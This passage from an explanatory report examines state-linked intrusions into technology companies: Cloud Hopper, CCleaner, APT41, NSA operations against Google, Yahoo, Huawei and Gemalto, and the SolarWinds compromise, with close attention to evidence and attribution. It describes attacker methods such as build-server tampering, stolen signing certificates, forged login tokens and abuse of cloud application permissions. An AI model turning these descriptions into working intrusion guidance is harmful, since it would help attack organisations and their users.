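The indictment does not name the providers. It describes one with an office in the New York area, whose affected clients were in at least 12 countries and in industries from banking to mining. Reuters identified eight: HPE, IBM, Fujitsu, Tata Consultancy Services, NTT Data, Dimension Data, Computer Sciences Corporation and DXC Technology. HPE merged its services arm with Computer Sciences Corporation in 2017 to create DXC. A later Wall Street Journal investigation, as summarized by Computing, added the Canadian firm CGI and the Finnish firm Tieto.

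Intrusions at HPE began well before Cloud Hopper. Its predecessor, Hewlett Packard, found malicious code on a server in 2012, and outside experts traced the infections back to at least January 2010. The company repeatedly tried to remove every known foothold at once, but the intruders kept returning for at least five years. They sometimes copied large amounts of data shortly before the company planned to remove them, and they repeatedly took whole directories of employees' credentials. According to a late 2016 presentation to executives, the intruders had compromised up to 122 systems that HPE managed, plus 102 that it planned to transfer to DXC.

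Providers did not always share what they knew with their clients. In 2015 investigators found that at least four machines dedicated to Sabre, an American company that runs travel reservation systems, were sending large amounts of data to an outside server. Two former HPE employees told Stubbs and colleagues that managers had cautioned them not to tell Sabre everything. An American security official complained that the government could ask providers, but not force them, to warn their customers.

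Other HPE clients included the Swedish telecoms manufacturer Ericsson and Huntington Ingalls, which builds nuclear submarines for the US Navy. Ericsson suffered five attacks from suspected Chinese spies between 2014 and 2017, and in 2016 its security team saw them enter through its connection to HPE. The intruders searched for documents containing particular words. Sometimes they seemed to want project schedules, and once they took an interest in product manuals, some of which were already public.

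The campaign's methods are much easier to establish than what it obtained. Reuters could not determine the full damage, and many victims did not know exactly what they had lost. Sabre said it had lost no traveler data but would not comment on other data. Huntington Ingalls was confident that nobody had breached its data through HPE or DXC, and IBM had earlier said it had no evidence that sensitive corporate data had been compromised. These companies had reasons to play down the harm, but the hackers also deleted files to hide their thefts, so a company could have lost data and honestly found no evidence of it.

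The 2018 indictment charged two Chinese men, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. Prosecutors alleged that they belonged to APT10, worked for a company in Tianjin and acted "in association with" the local bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. The charges also covered an earlier campaign, beginning around 2006, in which the group allegedly stole hundreds of gigabytes of data from technology companies and US government agencies. Countries including Germany, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand backed the accusation, which China denied.

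The attribution is strong for the campaign as a whole but less complete than the one for Yahoo. The indictment says the hackers worked in an office and kept Chinese working hours, but it quotes no instructions from the ministry. Western officials also told Reuters that several government-backed Chinese groups took part. The intruders' behavior varied so much between clients that investigators suspected several teams. One source compared some of them to "drunken burglars" who got lost in a company's systems and seemed to take files at random. APT10 may therefore not have carried out every intrusion through these providers.

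### CCleaner, 2017: millions of downloads and 40 targets

CCleaner is a free program that removes unneeded files from a PC. In August and September 2017, people who downloaded it from its maker, Piriform, also received malware. The Czech security company Avast had bought Piriform on July 18, apparently without knowing that intruders had already broken into Piriform's systems.

Avast's *Recent findings from CCleaner APT investigation reveal that attackers entered the Piriform* (2018) reconstructs the break-in from log files. At five in the morning on March 11, 2017, the attackers used TeamViewer, a program for controlling a computer remotely, to log in to a developer's unattended workstation. They succeeded at the first attempt, so they must have had the password. Avast could only speculate that the developer had used the same password for another service that had leaked it.

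The next night the attackers moved to a second computer. In April they installed a set of spying tools called ShadowPad on four machines, including a build server, which turns source code into the finished program. One tool recorded everything employees typed. The first tampered version of CCleaner appeared on August 2, almost five months after the break-in.

Cisco Talos (2017), the research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, noted in its first analysis that the tampered program had Piriform's valid digital signature. A signature shows only that a file came from the company and that nobody altered it after signing. It could not protect users because the attackers had added their code before Piriform signed the program.

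The malware's first stage collected the computer's name, its network domain, and lists of its installed software and running programs, and sent them to a server the attackers controlled. Cisco's researchers obtained that server's files and found a list of companies' domains. If an infected computer belonged to one of those companies, the server could send it a second program that could download more malware. iTnews' *Avast-spread CCleaner malware targeted tech companies* reported that the list included 23 technology companies, among them Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Samsung.

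Early reports gave conflicting numbers because part of the evidence was missing. Cisco Talos counted more than 700,000 infected machines and 20 that had received the second stage, but its data covered only four days in September. The attackers' database had crashed on September 10, probably because the server ran out of disk space. Avast later found that they had saved a backup on another server. With that copy, Avast's *Additional information regarding the recent CCleaner APT security incident* (2017) gave a nearly complete count:

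| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Installations of the tampered program | 2.27 million |
| PCs that contacted the attackers' server | 1,646,536 |
| PCs that received the second stage | 40 |

Security Boulevard's *40 Enterprise Computers Infected with Second-Stage CCleaner Malware* (2017) listed the owners of the infected computers. Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecommunications company, had 13 of the 40, and the Japanese IT company NEC had 10. Samsung had five, and Asus and Sony had two each. Chunghwa and NEC were not on the target list when investigators seized it. Avast inferred that the attackers had removed them after reaching enough machines, so the surviving list of 23 companies showed only the targets at the time it was seized.

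Nobody has shown publicly that the attackers stole anything from these companies. Delivery of the second stage to a PC does not prove that the intruders explored the company's network. Avast believed they planned to install ShadowPad as a third stage, but it found no sign of ShadowPad on any customer's computer. The discovery may have come before the attackers could do much with their access, but Avast never recovered a third-stage sample and could not be sure.

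The evidence for Chinese involvement comes mainly from code. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found that part of the malware matched a tool used by a group that researchers associate with China, known as APT17, Group 72 or Axiom. Cisco's researchers confirmed the match but warned that it was "by no means proof". The server's clock was also set to Chinese time, but anyone could have set it that way.

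Avast tried to avoid such easily forged clues, so it plotted the times of the operators' 83 connections to the main server. The pattern resembled an office worker's schedule, with few connections on Saturdays and almost none on Sundays. If the working day began at eight or nine in the morning, the operators were four or five hours ahead of Greenwich, which suggested Russia, Central Asia or India. China is eight hours ahead. Avast acknowledged that people in different time zones might have shared the work. In *New investigations into the CCleaner incident point to a possible third stage* (March 2018), Avast considered Axiom the likely culprit, partly because it believed the group had created ShadowPad. A Chinese group is the best guess on this evidence, but the working hours fit China poorly, and shared code does not show that a government ordered the intrusion.

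### APT41: source code and signing certificates

ShadowPad also appears in US charges against hackers known as APT41, Barium or Winnti. Security Affairs reported that an August 2019 indictment charged Zhang Haoran and Tan Dailin over attacks on high-technology and video game companies. A second indictment, the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jiang Lizhi* (2020), charged three officers of Chengdu 404, a Chinese company that presented itself as a network security provider. Together, the two cases involved more than 100 victims, including software developers, hardware manufacturers and telecommunications providers, according to Flashpoint's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged*.

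Prosecutors allege that the Chengdu 404 hackers stole source code and code-signing certificates. Hackers who obtain a certificate and its signing key can sign their own malware in the company's name, which makes computers that trust the company less likely to block it. They don't need to insert their code into the company's program before the company signs it, as the CCleaner attackers did at Piriform. The Cloud Hopper attackers also used stolen certificates, and investigators found that some of the malware on Ericsson's servers carried the signatures of big technology companies.

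The indictment's most detailed example is an unnamed European communications provider whose software was popular with businesses. Between June 2015 and February 2017, the hackers compromised dozens of its computers, viewed its source code and signing certificates, and took customers' login details, which they used to enter those customers' networks. One customer, an American hardware manufacturer, suffered more than $1 million in damages. In some of their supply-chain attacks, the hackers encrypted the malware so that it would unlock only on chosen victims' computers, which would make it much harder for anyone else who received the file to discover what it did.

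The evidence of state direction is weaker for Chengdu 404 than in the Yahoo indictment. Prosecutors describe the common goal as profit for the company and its hackers, who also extorted ransoms and used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. NDTV reported that the two indictments did not identify a strong official connection. The main evidence of a connection is a 2012 conversation in which Jiang Lizhi boasted of being "very close" to the Ministry of State Security. He and an associate agreed that this relationship protected him unless "something very big" happened, and Jiang advised the associate not to hack domestic targets. The conversation is better evidence that Chinese officials tolerated the hacking than that they ordered it.

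## Have Western intelligence agencies broken into technology firms?

American and British intelligence agencies have broken into technology firms, including American ones. The files that Edward Snowden leaked describe three operations by the US National Security Agency (NSA), two of them jointly with its British counterpart, GCHQ. Together, the agencies copied traffic from the private cables of Google and Yahoo, and sought the encryption keys that Gemalto, then the world's largest SIM card manufacturer, put on its cards. The NSA also entered the network of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment.

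As often with leaked documents, the agencies' aims are clearer than what they obtained, particularly at Gemalto.

### MUSCULAR: the cables between data centers

Google and Yahoo constantly copy users' data between data centers on several continents. They bought or leased fiber-optic cables to do this, and because nobody else used the cables, they had not encrypted all the traffic on them.

Suppose Maria's laptop encrypts each email before sending it to her provider, so a spy who taps her home connection sees only scrambled text. The provider's server decrypts the email when it arrives. If the provider then copies her mailbox to a second data center without encrypting it again, anyone who taps the cable between the two data centers can read everything in it.

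In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA and GCHQ were breaking into Google and Yahoo in a project called MUSCULAR. The article, by Barton Gellman and Ashkan Soltani, was part of the work that won the newspaper a Pulitzer Prize. One NSA slide has a sketch of the point where the public internet meets Google's internal network, with a smiley face and a handwritten note that encryption is "added and removed here!"

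GCHQ fed everything from the cables into a buffer that held three to five days of traffic. The NSA's tools then decoded the special data formats the companies used internally. Filters threw out material of no interest, such as the web pages Google had copied for its search engine. The British let the NSA supply 100,000 search terms.

According to an NSA tally dated January 9, 2013, MUSCULAR had collected 181,280,466 new records in the previous 30 days. Some showed only who had emailed whom and when, while others contained text, audio or video. It is not known how many people the records covered. MUSCULAR was a fairly small source by the NSA's standards. Another cable tap in Britain produced 14.1 billion records in the same 30 days, according to an NSA chart that the Post published later.

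The NSA could already legally compel both companies, under a program called PRISM, to hand over data that matched court-approved search terms. It was probably drawn to the cables because they lay outside the United States, where that court had no jurisdiction and the NSA could presume that people using a foreign link were foreigners. Collection on this scale would have been illegal inside the United States, where a judge had ruled in 2011 against a much smaller program that used similar methods. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied that it was using presidential authority to get around the legal limits.

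No official denied the tapping. *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013), an early version of the Post's article carried by The Tico Times, noted that the White House would neither confirm nor deny it. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said that the agency had no access to Google's or Yahoo's servers, but he was answering a question about databases at a public event and had not yet read the article. Reason carried the rejoinder that the Post had written about cables, not servers.

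Gellman told PBS that he did not know where the tap was or exactly how it worked. His evidence, apart from the agencies' own statements in the documents, was that the agencies were seeing material that existed only inside the companies' private networks. This is strong evidence that they had reached the private links, but they may not have hacked anything, since a telecoms company that ran the cables might have let them in. MUSCULAR is therefore a borderline case of a break-in, although neither Google nor Yahoo had agreed to it.

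Google had begun encrypting the links between its data centers before the Post's article appeared. A month before the article, its head of security engineering, Eric Grosse, had called the effort "an arms race" with government agencies. Google (2014) said that by March 2014 it was encrypting every Gmail message that moved between its data centers, which it had made a priority after the previous summer's revelations. Yahoo had announced no such plans when the article came out. It pledged to do so in November 2013, and The Next Web (2014) reported that it had encrypted all traffic between its data centers by March 31, 2014.

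Encryption makes a tapped cable nearly useless to anyone without the keys. It does not protect data from court orders under PRISM or from an intruder who has broken into the servers at either end.

### Shotgiant: inside Huawei's network

In March 2014 the New York Times and the German magazine Der Spiegel revealed that the NSA had broken into Huawei in an operation called Shotgiant. American officials had long suspected that Huawei might build back doors into its equipment for the Chinese military.

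*N.S.A. Breached Chinese Servers Seen as Security Threat* (Sanger and Perlroth, 2014) reported that the N.S.A. broke into Huawei's servers, partly to find any links between the company and the People's Liberation Army. An analyst hoped that learning Huawei's plans would lead the agency "back to the plans and intentions" of the Chinese government.

The other aim was to learn how to exploit Huawei's products. Many of the NSA's targets communicated over them, and the agency was interested in customers in Iran, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Kenya and Cuba. If the NSA understood the equipment well enough, it could spy on any network that used it, and attack those networks if the president ordered it. This aim did not depend on whether Huawei was guilty of anything or had ties to Beijing.

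The reports differ on when the operation began. Sanger and Perlroth date it to 2007 and say the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, had found a way into the Shenzhen headquarters by 2010. Der Spiegel's *Targeting Huawei* (2014) puts the start in early 2009. Der Spiegel also reports that the agency could read staff email from January 2009, so perhaps it spent the first two years looking for a way in.

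Huawei sent all its employees' email through a central office in Shenzhen, so access there gave the NSA a large share of it, including messages from the founder and chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, and the chairwoman, Sun Yafang. Der Spiegel reported that the NSA also copied a list of 1,400 customers and internal training documents for engineers, and gained access to the source code of individual products. According to one NSA document, the agency had "so much data that we don't know what to do with it".

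The claim that the NSA copied Huawei's source code rests on Der Spiegel's reading of a top-secret NSA presentation. The magazine did not say which products were involved or how much code was copied. Sanger and Perlroth mention only information about how Huawei's routers and switches worked, which might or might not include code. The presentation is still better evidence than the anonymous account of the theft of Google's login code, because it comes from the agency that carried out the intrusion. The public evidence is strongest on the NSA's aims, which are set out in a document the Times published. The Times based its account of the break-in on other documents, as HeraldNet noted. It also withheld technical details at the Obama administration's request, so how the NSA got in is still secret.

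The published documents don't show whether the NSA found the military links it was looking for. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee recommended keeping Huawei out of American mergers and takeovers, but its unclassified report cited no evidence that confirmed the suspicions. William Plummer, a Huawei executive, argued that if the NSA had spied on the company, it must know that Huawei was independent and should say so. But the NSA might have found something and kept quiet to protect its access. Still, the agency read the chief executive's email for years and no public proof emerged, which should count a little in Huawei's favor.

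In September 2023 China's Ministry of State Security alleged that the NSA began breaking into servers at Huawei's headquarters in 2009 and continued to monitor them. The ministry published no technical evidence of that intrusion, and its claim added little to what the newspapers had reported in 2014.

### Gemalto: the keys in SIM cards

Every SIM card contains a secret key, and the phone company has a copy. The phone and the network use the key to recognize each other and to encrypt calls and messages over the air. A spy who steals a copy can record the radio signals and decrypt them without leaving a trace on the network. The spy can also decrypt recordings made before the theft.

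Phone companies usually buy SIM cards with the keys already on them, and the manufacturer sends them a file with copies of the keys. Gemalto, incorporated in the Netherlands, made about two billion cards a year for some 450 phone companies. Like RSA with its login devices, it held secrets that many other companies relied on for their security.

The Intercept (2015) reported in February that GCHQ and the NSA had hacked into Gemalto and stolen such keys. It published 11 GCHQ documents, which describe two kinds of operation that are easy to confuse.

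The first was to intercept the key files on their way to the phone companies. Manufacturers often sent them by email or ordinary file transfer, with weak encryption or none. GCHQ picked out employees of phone companies and SIM manufacturers, searched their email for technical terms connected with the keys, and concentrated on the accounts that scored highest. In one two-week trial in early 2010, it went through the email of 130 people and obtained nearly 8,000 keys that it could match to particular phones. In another, it obtained 85,000 keys from six email addresses. The Intercept estimated that GCHQ collected millions of keys in three months. The method failed against Pakistani phone companies, which GCHQ thought might have switched to safer ways of sending keys.

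The second was to break into Gemalto itself. According to one slide, GCHQ had planted malware on several of the company's computers. The slide also reads "we believe we have their entire network".

This was probably an exaggeration. In 2011 GCHQ was still hoping that employees' email would help it get into Gemalto's French headquarters and reach the "core data repositories". It would hardly have needed that help if it had controlled the whole network a year earlier, unless it had since lost access.

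Gemalto at first found no trace of a break-in. Six days after the article appeared, Gemalto (2015) said that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened". It had detected two sophisticated attacks in 2010 without knowing who was behind them. In June somebody had tried to spy on the office network at a French site, and in July somebody had sent a phone company fake emails from Gemalto addresses with malware attached. Gemalto had also detected attempts to get into the computers of employees who dealt with customers.

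However, the company said that the intruders had reached only its office networks, which did not hold the keys, and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. It had also introduced a secure system for sending key files before 2010, so keys could have been intercepted only in rare cases.

Gemalto had a motive to reassure its customers, and it spent only a few days investigating events that were five years old. Its records might not have shown a deeper intrusion that went unnoticed at the time. But some of its arguments can be checked against the leaked documents. By Gemalto's count, SIM suppliers accounted for only 38 of the 1,719 exchanges of keys in one GCHQ table. It also said it had never sold cards to the Somali phone company from which GCHQ reportedly took 300,000 keys. GCHQ's list of Gemalto's key-loading centers included three countries where the company said it had none, which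 further weakens GCHQ's claim about the "entire network".

Gemalto claimed, less convincingly, that stolen keys would work only against old 2G networks. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had told The Intercept that keys mattered most for 3G and 4G, because spies had other ways of listening to 2G calls. Green's view is more plausible because newer phones also derive their encryption from the key on the SIM, although some phone companies add their own secret values or algorithms.

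The agencies very likely broke into Gemalto's office network, and they collected a great many SIM keys from across the industry. There is no good evidence that many of those keys came from inside Gemalto.

### Spying for security and stealing for business

The United States has long complained about Chinese hacking of American companies. When the Huawei story broke, the White House replied that American agencies broke into foreign networks for national security, while China stole secrets to help its state-run businesses. Spokeswoman Caitlin Hayden said "We do not give intelligence we collect to U.S. companies" to make them more competitive or more profitable.

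This rule restricts only the purpose of a hack and what happens to the material afterward, not who may be hacked or what may be copied. The NSA could therefore take a private company's source code and read its chief executive's email, much as Chinese hackers have done to American firms, without breaking the rule.

Shotgiant's two stated aims were both intelligence aims, so by that measure it obeyed the rule. No published document shows the NSA passing anything to Cisco, Huawei's main American competitor. The list of 1,400 customers would have been useful to Cisco's sales staff, but the NSA could also have used it to learn whose networks ran on Huawei equipment.

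The aims went beyond military ones. Der Spiegel quoted one NSA document expressing concern about Chinese efforts to make Western firms "less relevant", and another describing Huawei as a problem combining economics, counterintelligence and military influence. Techdirt's *Leak Shows NSA Breached Huawei's Internal Servers* concluded that the NSA was also trying to stop Huawei from taking business from Cisco. The quoted passages can be explained without that inference, because the NSA finds it easier to spy on a world that runs on American equipment and so had its own reasons to worry about Cisco's market share. But if American companies' sales count as a security interest, spying for national security becomes hard to distinguish from spying for commercial advantage.

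In *The NYT on NSA's Huawei Penetration*, Goldsmith (2014), a Harvard law professor and former senior Justice Department official, called the American distinction "self-serving hairsplitting" and the complaints about Chinese intrusions hypocritical. He is right about any complaint that China breaks into company networks at all, because the NSA does the same. The distinction also suits a country whose technology companies already lead the world and have less to gain from stolen designs.

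The distinction is more than hairsplitting, because a company can lose its market if its designs reach a competitor but may notice no loss if its code stays inside a spy agency. The bigger weakness is that outsiders cannot check whether a government follows the rule, since only the agency knows where the copies went.

The same difficulty arises with the Chinese cases. If the Aurora hackers did look up American surveillance orders to protect Chinese agents, they were doing what the United States considers legitimate espionage. The Cloud Hopper thefts would break the American rule against spying to benefit companies if the files went to Chinese manufacturers, but the public evidence mostly traces the files only as far as the hackers' servers.

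A government could follow the rule perfectly and still hack a company like Gemalto, which nobody suspected of wrongdoing. Its employees were targets because their email might give access to other people's phone calls.

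## How did the SolarWinds compromise reach major technology companies?

In the spring of 2020, thousands of organizations downloaded software updates containing a back door from SolarWinds, a Texas software company. The hackers, whom the US and UK governments later identified as the SVR, chose a small share of those organizations and broke further into their networks. They stole hacking tools from the security firm FireEye, downloaded parts of Microsoft's source code, and obtained a certificate that the email security company Mimecast used to connect to its customers' mailboxes. They also broke into companies that did not use SolarWinds software, such as the security firm Malwarebytes.

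The updates were for Orion, a program that lets a company monitor its whole computer network from one place. Orion needs access to much of the network to do this. *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that administrators commonly gave Orion "pervasive privileges", which made it a valuable target.

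### From the build server to the customer

Nobody has publicly established how the intruders got into SolarWinds. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* lists the most likely routes as a zero-day flaw in another company's product, password guessing (perhaps by password spraying), and a deceptive message to an employee.

The date of the first intrusion is also uncertain. Krebs on Security (2021) reported SolarWinds' initial finding that the intruders first compromised its development systems on September 4, 2019. By May 2021 the company had evidence that they had been inside since at least January 2019, which means they went undetected for nearly two years. The intruders read staff email and stole login details. They also moved files that SolarWinds believes held source code for Orion and other products, although it could not determine what was in them.

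In October 2019 the intruders added harmless code to an Orion update to see whether it would reach customers. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* describes these additions as empty classes, which are units of code that do nothing. The intruders added the back door, almost 4,000 lines long, in February 2020.

The intruders added the back door on SolarWinds' build server, where source code becomes the finished program. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool they used, which checked once a second whether the server had started to build Orion. When a build began, the tool replaced one source file with a copy that contained the back door, waited for the build to finish, and put the original file back. Before the swap, it checked that the original exactly matched the expected version, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and prompted the programmers to investigate.

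The source code repository never changed, so a programmer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the finished program, as Piriform had unknowingly signed the tampered CCleaner in 2017, and offered it to customers as a normal update.

Investigators called the back door SUNBURST. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) found that it did nothing for the first 12 to 14 days after installation. This delay made anyone who noticed strange traffic less likely to connect it with the update. SUNBURST also disabled some security programs and disguised its messages as the usage reports that Orion normally sends to SolarWinds.

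After the wait, SUNBURST looked up the internet address for a name under a domain the attackers controlled. The name included a coded version of the victim's network name, so the attackers could tell who had installed the update. They could reply with an address that permanently disabled the malware. If the victim interested them, they could instead direct the malware to a second server, from which they sent it commands.

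Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, said at the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021) that the intruders, once inside, first went for keys and tokens so that they could log in the way employees did. He said they then read the email and documents of particular people, as if they had a list of things to collect. Their next steps depended on the victim but often included stealing source code or other software.

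### Forged tokens for cloud email

In the earlier example, the cloud provider checked Maria's password and signed her token. Many large organizations prefer to do both on their own login server, and the cloud email service accepts any token that carries the organization's signature.

The SolarWinds intruders could move from a victim's own network to its cloud email by forging login tokens. Once they had administrator privileges on the network, they could steal the login server's signing key and use it to forge a token for any employee.

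A forged token of this kind leaves only a few traces. CISA advised victims to look for tokens with no matching login and for tokens that stayed valid unusually long, such as 24 hours in an organization where they normally expired after one hour.

Two witnesses at the Senate hearing gave different accounts of the weakness. George Kurtz, co-founder of CrowdStrike, blamed the design of Microsoft's login software for Windows networks and pointed out that the technique had been public since 2017. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, stressed that the intruders had always started on customers' own servers, never in Microsoft's cloud. Both companies sell security products and stood to gain from their version, but the two claims are compatible because the login servers on customers' premises often ran Microsoft's software.

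### How many organizations did the intruders enter?

In January 2021, CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021) put the number of affected Orion customers at about 18,000. It added that the intruders had gone further into "a much smaller number", including fewer than ten US government agencies. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021) gave more exact figures six weeks later. The main counts are:

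| What was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Customers that downloaded an affected version of Orion | Up to 18,000 | SolarWinds |
| US federal agencies that the intruders entered | 9 | White House |
| Private companies that the intruders entered | About 100 | White House |
| Customers that the intruders entered through SUNBURST | Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds |
| Microsoft customers that the intruders entered | About 60 | Microsoft |

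The figure of 18,000 counts downloads of the update, though it is often misread as the number of organizations hacked. Some customers never installed the update, and others installed it on a server without internet access, where the malware could not reach its operators.

SolarWinds based its lower figure on a statistical analysis of a sample of the malware's address lookups. The company had an interest in a low number, but the White House count is similar. That count may include some victims that the intruders reached by other routes. Early reports of more than 250 victims, which SecurityWeek recalled, were probably too high. By the White House figures, the intruders entered about one organization for every 165 that downloaded the update.

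Anne Neuberger, the official who gave the White House figures, said many of the hundred companies were technology firms, including some whose products could be used to launch further intrusions.

Smith told the senators that Microsoft estimated at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation. Senator Ron Wyden objected to the impression that nothing could have stopped such an adversary. The US tax agency had installed Orion on a server with no internet connection, so the malware was harmless there. In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), SolarWinds' new chief executive acknowledged that Orion did not need the internet to operate. Wyden was right that a simple firewall rule would have blocked this route, but the group could still have tried others, and even FireEye, a security company, had not blocked the connection.

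### Cisco, Intel, Nvidia and VMware

Lists of SolarWinds victims often include companies that installed the compromised update but, as far as anyone knows, suffered nothing worse. Pixel Envy's *Inside the SolarWinds Breach*, for example, quotes a Wired investigation that counted Intel, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among the infected.

An infected server is weak evidence of a break-in. CISA warned that even contact between a server and the attackers' domain did not show that the attackers had used the back door. A reply directing the malware to a second server was a much more worrying sign.

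Early reports about the tampered software named Cisco, Intel, Nvidia and VMware. In December 2020 each company said that it had so far found no evidence of harm. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that somebody had tried to load a hacking program onto one of its SolarWinds servers, and that its own security software had blocked the attempt. This suggests that the attackers had selected the company as a target, though they apparently got no further.

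The companies had customers to reassure, and some of these statements came within days of the discovery, when the investigations had barely begun.

### FireEye's discovery

FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, was in the business of investigating break-ins at other companies. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) describes how FireEye discovered that it had been broken into itself. In late November 2020, an alert showed that a second phone had been registered to an employee's account to receive login codes. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but FireEye checked with the employee, who had not registered one.

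More than 100 employees worked on the investigation. They found that the intruders had taken some of FireEye's "Red Team" tools, which imitated real attackers to test customers' defenses. None of the tools exploited a zero-day flaw. FireEye announced the theft on December 8 and published more than 500 countermeasures so that other companies could detect the tools. By late February 2021, it had seen no sign that anyone had used the stolen tools.

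FireEye still did not know how the intruders had got in. The earliest trace of them was on a server that ran Orion, so FireEye's analysts disassembled the software. The update had 18,000 files, and they had to read over a million lines of low-level code to find the back door. Mandia told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that this was "the last place you'd look".

FireEye told SolarWinds about the compromise on December 12 and disclosed it publicly the next day. FireEye then worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy, an internet domain company, to make the attackers' domain reply with one of the addresses that made the SUNBURST malware shut down. This stopped the back door on infected servers, but it did not remove intruders who had already moved elsewhere in a network.

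Others had come close to finding the back door months earlier. beSpacific's *The Untold Story of the Boldest Supply-Chain Hack Ever* quotes Wired's account of a suspected breach at the US Justice Department. The department's investigators contacted SolarWinds and mentioned a specific file, but the company's engineers could not find a flaw. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* acknowledged two earlier customer reports that the company had failed to resolve at the time. One of them, which SolarWinds had investigated with the customer and two security companies, may be the Justice Department case.

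### Microsoft's source code

Microsoft also found the tampered Orion software on its network. In an internal investigation, Microsoft (2021) found that the intruders first viewed a file in one of its source code repositories in late November 2020. They lost access when Microsoft secured the accounts they were using but kept trying to get back in until early January, weeks after the campaign became public. Microsoft's summary of the investigation does not explain how they gained access to those accounts.

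In nearly all the repositories they entered, the intruders opened only a few files, which they had found by searching. In a small number they went further and downloaded some of the code. It covered parts of three products:

- Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, including some of the code for identity and security
- Intune, which companies use to manage employees' phones and computers
- Exchange, its email software

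The intruders' search terms suggested they were looking for secrets such as passwords and keys. Microsoft checked the repositories, including older versions of the code, and found no working credentials for its live systems. It also found no evidence that the intruders had reached customer data or used its systems to attack others.

The code may still have been useful to the intruders. iTnews' *SolarWinds hackers studied Microsoft authentication, email source code* pointed out that the intruders, who were breaking into organizations by abusing logins, had seen Microsoft's code for checking customers' logins. They could search a downloaded copy for flaws at leisure, as the Aurora hackers could with the code of Google's login system.

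The theft at Microsoft is much better established than the one at Google because Microsoft itself named the products involved. The claim that nothing worse happened depends on Microsoft's own investigation, which no outsider has been able to check in full.

### Mimecast's certificate

Mimecast filters and stores other companies' email, so its products need access to their mailboxes. Some of these products used a digital certificate to authenticate to Microsoft's cloud. Anyone who stole the certificate and its private key could pose as Mimecast and connect to a customer's mailboxes.

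In January 2021, after a warning from Microsoft, Mimecast disclosed that intruders had compromised one of its certificates. About 10% of its customers used a connection that relied on the certificate, but Mimecast said the intruders had targeted only a handful of them. It asked customers who used the connection to delete it and set up a new one with a different certificate.

Mimecast later confirmed that the intruders had entered through the Orion back door. They had also downloaded some of Mimecast's source code and accessed encrypted login details that customers had given the company. Mimecast thought the stolen code was too incomplete to build a working copy of its service, but an intruder can find flaws or secrets without the complete code.

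The Mimecast case shows why Neuberger was especially worried about technology firms. The intruders used one supplier, SolarWinds, to reach another, Mimecast, and then tried to use Mimecast's credentials to reach its customers.

### Malwarebytes and other victims without Orion

Malwarebytes did not use SolarWinds software, but in January 2021 it said that the group behind the SolarWinds compromise had abused an email protection program with permission to access its Microsoft cloud accounts. The intruders had read a limited number of internal emails. Malwarebytes found no sign that they had reached its source code or the systems that produce its software.

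The program was dormant, but its permission still worked. According to CISA, the intruders' general method was to add their own credentials to an existing cloud application, which let them use all the access the victim had already granted it. They could then collect email through the application with little sign of unusual activity. The same group used an OAuth application against Microsoft three years later.

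CrowdStrike reported that intruders had tried to read its email through the account of a company that resold Microsoft products. The attempt failed because CrowdStrike did not use Microsoft's cloud email.

In another case CISA cites, the security firm Volexity found that the intruders had stolen a secret key from a system that checked login codes. They used the key to make a cookie that let them skip the check, much as the Yahoo hackers had forged cookies from stolen data. Elsewhere, they guessed passwords or used password spraying.

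Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the hearing, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the group had reached as many as 30% of its victims without going through SolarWinds. Ramakrishna called the name "SolarWinds attack" a misnomer for this reason. He had an interest in dissociating his company from the campaign, but he was right that the group did not depend on Orion.

The list of victims is probably incomplete. In early 2021 companies were not generally required to report intrusions to the government, and Warner noted that the public might never have heard of this one if FireEye had not disclosed it. Amazon, whose cloud servers the attackers had used, declined to testify.

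### Attribution to the SVR

The intruders left little evidence of who they were. Kurtz testified that they had removed the identifying marks that programmers' tools usually leave in malware. FireEye compared the intrusion with 17 years of its own cases and found no match. It also asked Microsoft and US intelligence agencies about the internet addresses the attackers had used, and none had seen them before.

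FireEye therefore relied mainly on the intruders' behavior. CyberScoop reported that the careful collection of data, the specific keyword searches and the type of breach had all pointed the company toward Russia. Mandia told the senators that the evidence fitted Russian espionage best and did not fit what he had seen from China, North Korea or Iran. His expert judgment deserves some weight, but a careful intruder from another country could have behaved the same way.

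The other companies differed in how confidently they attributed the intrusion to Russia. Smith said Microsoft had seen "substantial evidence" that pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence service and none that pointed anywhere else. CrowdStrike, which had investigated the break-in at SolarWinds itself, could neither confirm nor contradict the Russian attribution.

In January 2021, the US government described the operation as "likely Russian in origin." On April 15, the US and UK governments attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, but neither published the intelligence behind this conclusion. The attribution is still fairly strong because both governments made it, and two companies with direct evidence had already independently suspected Russia. However, outsiders cannot check the governments' basis for naming the SVR in particular.

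On the same day, the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and announced new sanctions, including on six Russian technology companies that it accused of supporting Russian intelligence services. Ashdown (2021) noted that the official explanation for these measures covered more than SolarWinds. The White House said it was responding to Russian actions against US "sovereignty and interests", which also included election interference. News reports, however, often treated the measures as a punishment for SolarWinds.

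Russia denied any involvement. In May 2021 the SVR's director, Sergei Naryshkin, told the BBC that he was flattered by the accusation but could not take credit for other people's work.

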